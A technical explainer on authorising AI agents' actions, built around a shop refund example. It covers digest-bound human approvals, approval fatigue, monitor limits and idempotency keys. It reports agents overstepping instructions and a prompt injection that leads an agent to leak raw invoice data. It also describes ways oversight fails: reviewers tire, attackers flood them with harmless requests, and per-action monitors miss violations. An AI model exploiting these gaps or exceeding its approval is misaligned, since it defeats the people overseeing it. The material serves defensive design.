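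The result covers only one kind of rule. Pandey and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce the other rules they consider, such as limits on consent and delegation, if it has a sufficiently detailed record of a single run. In a live test, an agent broke a rule about combined consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that tracked how the consents combined prevented all the violations.

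For the scheduling rule, nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the runs when they checked each action separately, but flagged them when they received both runs together. None of the six guardrail products that Pandey and colleagues surveyed makes such comparisons. In a separate offline test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of violation. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the model's own behaviour, since no monitor caught anything, so alignment prevented violations that authorization could not.

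## Human review: what an approval covers

The shop's refund policy can hold a call until a supervisor accepts it. The reviewer gets a complete description of one action, including the facts that make it appropriate (its preconditions). The review produces a record of who accepted or rejected the action and, if it was accepted, when the acceptance expires. In this section's version of the example, the shop has lowered the threshold for supervisor review from 100 euros to 50, so Lena's 80-euro refund has to wait for Marta, a supervisor.

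Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval during a run in 15 of 21 production agent systems. According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), such an approval protects against misuse only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it and it commits to exactly the action that runs. A "yes" in the chat fails the first condition if the agent can also write to that chat, and a click that approves a whole session fails the second.

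### Approving a goal or an exact action

If Marta approved the goal "sort out Lena's complaint", the agent might refund 80 euros, send a new grinder or offer a voucher, and Marta would not know which she had approved.

The UT Austin slides on authorization describe a risky design in which a program receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and a credential for the live system. The program works out whose grades to change and whom to email only while it is running. In the safer design, it prepares the complete request and a person approves it. The slides' sample request, for a make-up quiz, lists the course, the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. Its preconditions are that the student has made no attempts and nobody has published the quiz.

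Reading an order doesn't need this much preparation. The slides match the control to the consequences of an action and to how easily someone can reverse it. With examples from the shop, the levels look like this:

| Kind of action | Example | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read order 4471 | Automatic, with narrow credentials |
| Local and reversible | Draft a reply to Lena | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
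| Shared and reversible | Put the draft in the team's queue | Notify people |
| External, with consequences | Refund 80 euros | A person approves the exact action |
| Irreversible or destructive | Delete a customer's account | Two people, or an emergency procedure |

*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) also recommends approval for every movement of money. The shop's 50-euro threshold is looser, so supervisors have less work, but small refunds go through without review.

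### From request to receipt

Applied to Lena's refund, the scheme in the slides has seven steps:

1. **Prepare.** The harness writes out the complete refund request, with its preconditions, but does not send it.
2. **Compute the digest.** The harness computes a digest of the request. Any change to the request would produce a different digest.
3. **Record the approver and time.** Marta, who has logged in, reads the request and accepts it. The system stores her identity and the time alongside the digest.
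4. **Set an expiry.** The approval expires after 15 minutes.
5. **Allow one use.** The approval contains a nonce, a random number that the system accepts only once.
6. **Recheck.** Just before sending the request, the harness compares the digests and tests every precondition again.
7. **Write a receipt.** The harness records who approved the refund, what it rechecked and what the payment provider actually did.

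After the fifth step, the stored record could look like this:

```json
{
  "action": {
    "operation": "issue_refund",
    "order_id": "4471",
    "amount": "80.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "preconditions": {
      "buyer": "customer-lena",
      "already_refunded": "0.00"
    }
  },
  "approval": {
    "action_sha256": "5e1c...",
    "approver": "marta",
    "issued_at": "2026-11-12T10:00:00+01:00",
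    "expires_at": "2026-11-12T10:15:00+01:00",
    "nonce": "c07a..."
  }
}
```

The same fields in a different order would give a different digest, so the system needs one fixed way of writing them. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard for this. Marta also has to read a description of the data the digest covers, because otherwise the action shown to her can differ from the action run.

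The digest detects changes to the request, but not to the facts behind it. If a colleague refunds Lena by phone at 10:05, the stored request still shows that nobody has refunded her, and its digest still matches. Only rechecking the order database reveals the phone refund. The slides' rule is then to stop, prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval". Lena could still get two refunds if a colleague issues one between the recheck and the harness's own refund, unless the refund server checks the balance and records the refund in a single step.

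The receipt matters because the agent's account of what it did is not evidence. In Lena's case, the receipt would include the provider's refund number and the amount that left the shop's account, which an auditor can compare with the approved request.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes another way to keep the arguments fixed. The system saves the complete call, suspends it and later resumes from the saved copy, so the model cannot rewrite the arguments. The facts behind a saved call can still go out of date, so the call needs the same recheck.

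*Agenra* is stricter about what counts as the same action. Its one-use permit covers particular stored values. If an agent has approval to send a summary and then regenerates it, the permit doesn't cover the new copy, even if the text is identical. A failed call uses up the permit, just as it counts against a quota, so another attempt needs a new approval.

### Who may approve

Marta's name in the record is weak evidence that she gave the approval unless she has logged in. The harness should take her name from her login, as it does for Lena.

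Marta also needs the right to approve this refund. Holloran argues that the person who clicks "approve" must be allowed to perform the action themselves. Otherwise, an employee who can't issue a $5,000 refund by hand could issue one by approving the agent's request. Holloran recommends checking the approver's permission again when the call runs, since people may have changed jobs while the request waited in a queue.

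That rule is a sensible default, but some organisations separate the two rights so that the person who approves a payment can't also make it. The shop could define a separate right to approve refunds, with its own limit. In *Agent-First Tool API*, each tool's permission policy determines who receives the request.

Lena can't fill this role because she can't approve the refund on the shop's behalf. The shop may ask her to confirm that she wants a refund and not a new grinder, and her answer is good evidence of what she wants. With a coding agent on someone's own laptop, the person who asks for the work usually also owns the files, so one click can both confirm what they want and authorize the action.

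### Approval does not reverse a denial

In a design for its agent platforms, Microsoft lists "requires approval" and "deny" as separate results of a policy check. Marta's acceptance meets the condition attached to "requires approval", but it shouldn't override a denial.

Suppose the order arrived three months ago, outside the 30-day limit. The policy denies the refund, so the request should never reach Marta. If the shop wants supervisors to make exceptions, it can write a rule that lets them approve late refunds of up to 100 euros. The check then returns "requires approval" for Lena's request, and Marta has the shop's authority to approve it.

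Anthropic says that Claude Code, its coding agent, applies deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, a matching deny rule blocks the call without asking anyone, even if a hook has already returned "allow". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also lists actions that its browser agent must not take even if the user permits them, including purchases and permanent deletions.

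The permissions on a user's account can also limit what an approval allows. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computations on shared machines. The agent runs under the scientist's identity and uses her credential for the job scheduler. The system can ask her to approve actions that change something, but her approval doesn't give the agent any access that she lacks.

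### "Approved" in the log

An employee who finds "approved by Marta, 10:00" in the log may infer that the shop permitted the refund and that the approval is still valid. Neither follows. If the harness asked Marta without consulting the policy, she may have accepted a refund that the shop forbids. Even a proper approval can stop being enough within minutes:

| After Marta accepts at 10:00 | Does the digest still match? | What should stop the refund |
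|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount | No | Comparing the digests |
| A colleague refunds Lena by phone | Yes | Rechecking the preconditions |
| The harness is still waiting at 10:20 | Yes | The expiry time |
| The harness presents the approval again | Yes | The used nonce |
| Marta loses her supervisor role | Yes | Checking her rights again |
| The shop suspends all refunds after a fraud | Yes | Checking the policy again |

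The log entry is true in every row, because Marta did accept a refund of 80 euros at 10:00. Four of the six rows depend on facts that change outside the approval record, or on a count of its uses, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether the approval covers the action. The monitor in *Agenra*, like that of any such system, can verify that an approval exists and mark it as used, but it cannot verify that the reviewer judged correctly.

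### When 80 euros becomes 90

At 10:04, Lena adds that she also paid 10 euros for delivery, which the shop refunds when goods arrive broken. The agent changes the refund to 90 euros. The policy allows this amount with a supervisor's approval, and Marta would very probably approve it, but she has approved only 80 euros. The new request has a different digest, so the harness has to ask her again.

European payment law has a similar rule, known as dynamic linking, for customers who pay online. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code. The rule covers customers' payments and not a shop's refunds, but Kodathala and colleagues use it as a model for approving agents' actions.

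In a question to the European Banking Authority, the European Banking Federation argued for some tolerance when the final amount differs from the one the customer approved. In its example, an online grocery shop weighs the vegetables at four in the morning and the price changes slightly, but the customer is no longer at her computer. The Federation said that she knew the amount might change, so asking her to authenticate again would cause delays and abandoned orders without making the payment any safer. She could also claim a refund if the final amount was more than she could reasonably have expected.

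The European Banking Authority accepted only part of this. If the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must be the same. If it isn't, a card payment can go through for any amount up to what the customer agreed to. If the final amount is higher, her bank must authenticate her again or decline the payment.

Lena's refund is closest to a payment with a known amount, because the delivery charge was already in the shop's records. By analogy, Marta's approval covers exactly 80 euros, and even a refund of 70 would need a new approval. If the shop can't determine the amount beforehand, for example because the refund involves a currency conversion, it can ask Marta to approve a maximum. Kodathala and colleagues allow this kind of approval if it names the field that may vary and sets a bound, a number of uses and an expiry.

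The payment regulation ties the code for a batch to the total amount and the named payees. If Marta approved twelve refunds on those terms, the harness could move 20 euros from one customer's refund to another's without changing the total or the payees. Tying her approval to a digest of the full list, including each customer's amount, would prevent this.

### When nobody answers

If Marta is at lunch when the request arrives, a system that treats her silence as approval would issue the refund without the review the policy requires. The UT Austin slides forbid treating "operator unavailable" as implied permission. The blocked program should return the reason it stopped, the current facts and a proposed next request, so that whoever picks up the case can decide quickly. In sample code from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the program waits five minutes for approval to send an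 email and skips the email if none arrives.

For runs with nobody present, Anthropic offers a "don't ask" mode that denies any call that would otherwise prompt for permission. Calls the developer has approved in advance still run.

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that OpenAI's agent could sometimes proceed after asking for feedback and getting none. That may be reasonable when the agent asks which restaurant the user prefers, but it would be wrong when a payment requires the user's approval. A system therefore needs to distinguish requests for information from requests for permission.

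Waiting for approval inconveniences Lena. Under the design in *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent can tell her that her request is pending, continue with other work and resume the call when the approver answers. If the approver rejects the call, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on to her. The shop could also send requests that Marta hasn't answered to another supervisor.

### How products ask

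Products differ mainly in how much a single click covers.

| Way of asking | What the person accepts | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Once per action | One described action | Marta accepts 80 euros for order 4471 |
| Per session | A type of action until the session ends | Marta accepts all refunds in this chat |
| Standing rule | Every future action that matches | Marta accepts all refunds for broken grinders |
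| Return of control | Nothing, because the person acts herself | Marta issues the refund by hand |
| Live supervision | The agent working while she watches | Marta watches the agent use the payment site |

Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes the first approach in Work, the company's agent product, which asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* separates permission to access a website from approval of an important action. A user can let the agent visit a travel site freely, but the agent is still meant to ask before it confirms a booking.

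According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of the company's coding agent can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Claude Code can also save an approval as a rule that applies in future sessions. For example, when it asks to run the command `npm test`, the user can tell it to stop asking about `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any further text, so choosing this option allows many commands besides the one shown. Anthropic limits the risk by offering such options only when the prompt can show everything they would allow.

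A plan is more specific than a goal but less specific than an exact action. In one version of Claude in Chrome, the user approves a list of websites and an approach, and the agent then works independently within them. The user must still approve sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. Wang and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for the coding agent Devin, in which a person reviews the plan and later the finished code.

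Some systems let the reviewer edit a request before approving it. If Marta changes 80 euros to 60, the approval has to cover the edited version. A comment is a less reliable way to make the change. When a Claude Code user selects "yes" and attaches a comment, the software runs the action before giving the model the comment. If the shop's system worked that way and Marta answered "yes, but only 60 euros", Lena would receive 80. Marta would have to reject the request and give the lower amount as her reason.

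Agents commonly return control to the user for logins. ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses at a sign-in page, and the user enters her password in a form that the model can't read. The agent then continues in the signed-in session, which remains available for later tasks until it expires. One login therefore gives the agent access for many actions, although important steps still require separate confirmation.

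OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, describes live supervision. A "watch mode" required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites and paused it when the user became inactive, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported. Watching lets the user stop a mistake, but it doesn't record that the user approved any particular action, so the product also asked for confirmation before high-impact actions.

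## How much protection human approval gives

A complete record of Marta's approval doesn't show whether she would have rejected a bad refund. Researchers can test this by giving reviewers some bad requests and counting how many they approve. They also have to count the good requests that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything never approves a bad one. Much of the evidence from 2026 concerns coding agents, which ask for permission to run commands and change files.

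### Approvals that stopped nothing

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are GitHub issues. In 158 reports, the agent caused confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive. The others demonstrate an attack or describe a weakness.

User review played a part in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them approval was automatic, often because the user had turned on "YOLO mode", which runs every action without a prompt. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which the user couldn't have learned by reading the prompt more carefully.

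These numbers don't give a failure rate or measure how much damage approvals prevented, because people rarely file a report when an approval prompt works.

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous ones. Anthropic got more useful evidence from a test with commands known to be dangerous, reported in a blog post from Hyrax. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

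Fatigue can't be the main problem if people missed five out of six dangerous commands while they were fresh, though the decline is consistent with the usual explanation that reviewers get tired. Anthropic published its comparison to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in the outcome.

### How approval fatigue develops

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even a diligent reviewer can reach that point. Suppose 99 of every 100 requests that reach Marta are fine. When she reads one carefully, she nearly always gives the answer she would have given without reading. Skipping the details saves her time immediately, while a bad refund may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. Each uneventful approval makes the next quick click seem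 more reasonable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people don't easily switch in the middle of a task. An agent's user also has two conflicting jobs, because she wants the task finished but has to look for reasons to stop it. Over time, people who leave work to an agent get less practice at it and become worse at judging the result. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

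Code review provides some evidence of the change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code contributions on GitHub, by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenths of the reviews. The same projects approved less human-written code as the months passed, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise.

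Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to trust them more. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from deciding in a few seconds whether to let a command run.

Many developers admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 77 percent said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or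 gaining higher privileges.

Reviewing code carefully or knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agents' actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70 percent compared with 43 percent). This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

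Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on what they said about themselves, so the true level of inattention could well be higher.

### When more prompts lead to more misses

If attention runs out, a shop can make its reviews worse by asking for more of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many requests have already arrived:

```
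reliability = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, n - C))

n = the request's place in the reviewer's queue
C = the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring
```

With a capacity of 25 requests, the reviewer catches every harmful one among the first 25. The chance of catching a harmful request then drops by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20 percent at the 65th and stays there.

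The example below applies this curve to Marta, and all its other numbers are invented. The shop's agents make 10 harmful calls a day, and a guardrail scores each call for risk. Marta gets more approval prompts if the shop lowers the risk threshold for approval. The calls reach her as they occur, with the harmful ones spread evenly through the day.

| Prompts a day | Harmful calls among them | Marta's average detection rate | Harmful calls she approves | Harmful calls she never sees | Total missed |
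|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 100% | 0.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 6 | 87% | 0.8 | 4 | **4.8** |
| 100 | 8 | 56% | 3.6 | 2 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 9 | 38% | 5.6 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 400 | 10 | 29% | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |

Of the five settings, 50 prompts a day lets the fewest harmful calls through, but that is still almost half of them. With 25 prompts, Marta makes no mistakes, but most of the harmful calls never reach her. With 400, they all reach her and she approves seven of them.

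The shop could also reduce misses by splitting 100 prompts between Marta and a colleague with the same capacity, who would miss 3.0 harmful calls in total. If Marta could sort all 400 requests and start with the riskiest, she would miss only 3.6, because the extra prompts would come after the ones that matter most. But sorting them all means waiting for the day's requests to come in, and a customer in a chat can't always wait that long.

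Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 coding actions. He had labelled them by hand, and a combination of fixed rules and a language model had scored them for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64 percent of actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 percent when the reviewer received everything. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 percent of actions, and 22 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39 percent when the reviewer received everything.

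Turan states that this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands from the start. The simulation therefore shows that more review *can* reduce safety, but not how much review a real supervisor can do before that happens.

He measured how far three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict employee, agreed on which actions were risky. Their agreement was moderate, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Because the reviewers were language models, the score is weak evidence about human disagreement.

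An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker submitted harmless requests before a malicious one. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless requests got the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 harmless requests. At the shop, someone could file dozens of genuine refund requests just above 50 euros before trying a fraudulent one.

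### What the reviewer gets to read

Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't help when a prompt leaves out the important fact. In one scenario from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look right, but the problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

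*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
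| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The final version combines only facts already in the log into a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer still has to compare this statement with the user's restriction.

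Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the effect of rearranging it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the last version reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either version.

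Half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept people alert. A supervisor who meets one bad refund in a thousand would have much less reason to read the history. The better prompts also took about twice as long as the short description, so a shop can use them only if it asks for fewer approvals.

A clearer display can also raise confidence more than accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily recognised that something was wrong when a check visibly failed, but they often missed a defect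 that produced no error message, while remaining highly confident.

The shop could therefore run its fixed checks before it asks Marta. A warning that "this order already has a refund" gives her a specific reason to stop, so she doesn't have to find the problem herself in a page of order history.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to let people decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The user's instructions required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the instructions.

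One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left the other ten to the user. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Permission design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time spent |
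|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model screens actions first | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach, because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then usually said yes when the agent asked them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

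"Never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but also 11 actions that the user's instructions required. The categories were broad, which may have encouraged people to choose "ask". However, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach that day. They could not have known in advance that it would block nothing they needed.

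People with rules approved 67 percent of the overreach at the prompts, compared with 40 percent in the group asked to review every action, and Yan can't explain why. The comparison covers only the actions that people's own rules sent back to them. Yan also added participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, but the first 94 participants gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the rules group and the group that reviewed every action remained reliable.

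Approving every action may have worked well partly because the day was short. Eighteen prompts take a couple of minutes, while the sharp decline in Anthropic's test appeared after 50 or more. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a shop can't judge its approval system by asking supervisors whether they feel in control.

### Whether to keep a person in the loop

Many researchers hold that a person should make a considered decision before any high-stakes action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval, while a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance, so somebody has to judge them as they happen. They suggest designing for reviewer fatigue with deliberate pauses, rotation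 of reviewers and practice that maintains their skills. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that the person must be asked before an irreversible action, because asking afterwards only notifies them and gives them no control over it.

Several findings support this position. People who approved every action in Yan's experiment blocked more overreach than people with rules, and still let 94 percent of the required actions through. The workflow experiment shows that better information can cut harmful approvals by more than half. Mistakes are also often permanent. In the reports with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40 percent of the damage could not be undone. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual prompts. This difference suggests that people use their judgement when a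 request is worth reading, although they may just find more to change in a plan.

The opposing view is that modern agents act too quickly and too often for people to review each action, so developers should rely on fixed rules, isolation and the ability to undo mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that approval of individual actions is "already showing strain", and notes that Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The 80 reports of automatic approval and the falling detection rate in Anthropic's test support this view. Turan's model supports it only to the extent that real reviewers tire as he assumes.

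Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. It takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can inspect the effects and undo them. It asks the user before the agent reads something sensitive, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

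Automatic enforcement also reduced harm in the workflow study. When the software that traced the origin of files could block actions without a reviewer, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs instead of 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. Yan's results limit the case for rules, however, because rules give no protection if the people who write them leave the decision open.

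The two positions overlap considerably. Zhong and colleagues keep a person for sensitive access and the final review, and few defenders of human approval want a prompt for every file an agent reads. The hard cases are actions that matter and happen often, such as 80-euro refunds. Marta can review 20 refunds a day properly, but not 2,000. At that volume, the shop would do better to rely on its refund policy, hold payments for an hour so that it can cancel them, and have her examine the unusual refunds. Holding a payment makes it reversible, much as YoloFS does for files, but only until the money leaves.

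None of these experiments studied people who approve payments as their job. The evidence is good enough to show that an approval button alone doesn't make an agent safe, but too limited for a shop to estimate how many approvals a trained supervisor can handle.

### What only the user knows

Developers interrupt their agents mostly over misunderstandings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent cited a risky or destructive command. Similarly, 67 percent of practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended.

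People can contribute what they know without approving every step. Experienced users of Claude Code let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

Yan's overreach actions show why a policy can't supply this knowledge. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The instructions didn't ask for it, but 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action allowed it. Some may have clicked without thinking, but others may have been glad of the help, and the experiment would then count their sensible decision as a failure to block overreach.

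Lena asked only whether she could get a refund, and the shop's policy let the agent issue one at once. Marta would probably have approved it too, since the order was genuine and the amount was right. Only Lena knew she would have preferred a new grinder, and the agent could have found out by asking her before it sent the money.

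## Idempotency: whether the action has already happened

Suppose the agent does ask Lena, and she wants the money. The harness sends the refund request and the payment provider pays 80 euros to her card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the harness has only a timeout error. If it sends the request again, Lena may get 160 euros. If it gives up after every such error, some customers will never get their refunds.

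An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. In mathematical notation, f(f(x)) = f(x), where x is the state of a system and f(x) is its state after the operation. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, because doing it twice still leaves it at 20, but turning it up by 2 degrees isn't, because doing it twice raises it by 4. Similarly, marking order 4471 as refunded is idempotent, but paying Lena 80 euros isn't.

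Idempotency is defined by an action's effect, so the reply can differ when the action is repeated. Deleting a file a second time may return an error, but the file is still gone.

To make a payment idempotent, a service must be able to recognise a repeated request, usually by its idempotency key. The service takes the request and the key, and returns either a new result or the stored result of the first attempt.

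### What idempotency does not mean

An idempotent action may still change things, do harm or be impossible to undo.

| Action | Idempotent? | Read-only? | Reversible? | Can one call do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 4471 | Yes | Yes | Nothing to reverse | Yes, if it exposes the order to the wrong person |
| Set the order's status to "returned" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the status is wrong |
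| Delete a customer's account | Yes | No | Often not | Yes |
| Add an item to a basket | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Email Lena | No | No | No | Yes, if the content is wrong |

A tool's name is weak evidence that the tool is safe to call more than once. In a talk at an MCP developer conference, Munjal described a tool named `ensure_user` that appeared to do little more than read but replaced an API key on every call. Three retries locked out three integrations. A server could still have marked the tool as idempotent with `idempotentHint`, since nobody verifies that annotation.

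### What a timeout leaves open

When the refund request times out, there are three possibilities:

- The request never reached the provider, so Lena has no refund.
- The provider paid Lena, but the confirmation never reached the harness.
- The request is still in a queue somewhere, and the provider will pay Lena later.

The harness gets the same error in all three cases. According to *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, restoring the connection doesn't show whether the original request succeeded. Status 500, which a server returns after an internal error, also leaves the outcome uncertain, because the operation may have taken effect before the error.

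The shop's own records don't show whether the refund has already happened. Its order database records a refund only when the confirmation arrives, so `order.refunded` is still zero, and the refund policy would allow another 80 euros. Some payment providers refuse to refund more than the customer paid, which would stop a second full refund but not a second refund of 20 euros for a scratch on the grinder. The provider in this example makes no such check.

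A harness that retries until it gets a confirmation performs every action at least once, and one that never retries performs it at most once. For a retried refund to be issued exactly once, some component has to recognise the repeated request.

### How a service uses a key

The harness creates the key before the first attempt, saves it with the refund request and sends it with every attempt. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes roughly this procedure at the receiving end:

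1. The service looks up the key.
2. If the key is new, the service performs the refund and saves the result under the key.
3. If the key has a saved result and the parameters match, the service returns that result without paying again.
4. If the parameters differ from those of the first request, the service returns an error.
5. If the first request is still running, the service reports a conflict, and the harness should wait and try again with the same key.

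With an idempotency key, the harness can resend Lena's refund without finding out what happened to the first request. The provider returns the original confirmation if it has already paid her, and pays her if the first request never arrived.

The fourth step matters when the amount changes. Suppose the first attempt was for 80 euros, and the harness then uses the same key to request 90. If the provider replayed the old result, the shop might record 90 euros although Lena got 80. If it treated the request as new, she would get 170. With a new key, the provider would also pay both amounts. Stripe therefore tells developers to confirm that the original operation failed and isn't still running before they send a corrected one.

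Services differ in what they store and for how long. The first version of Stripe's API saves errors as well as successes, so a request that ended in status 500 returns the same 500 on every retry. The second version tries to finish the failed work and returns an updated response. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the first version and uses a 30-day window in the second, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. After a service deletes a key, the same key can start a new refund. Even the name of the header that carries the key has no finished standard yet. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes one, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

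If a request to the first version is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The shop should instead look up the refund, inspect the request in its Stripe account and check for webhook events, the messages Stripe sends when something changes. If the shop stores its own reference number with the refund, these records are easier to match with Lena's order.

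The service also has to keep one caller's keys separate from another's. AdCP, a protocol for advertising agents, stores each result under both the caller and the key. It compares a digest of the new request with a digest of the original to detect changed parameters without comparing every field.

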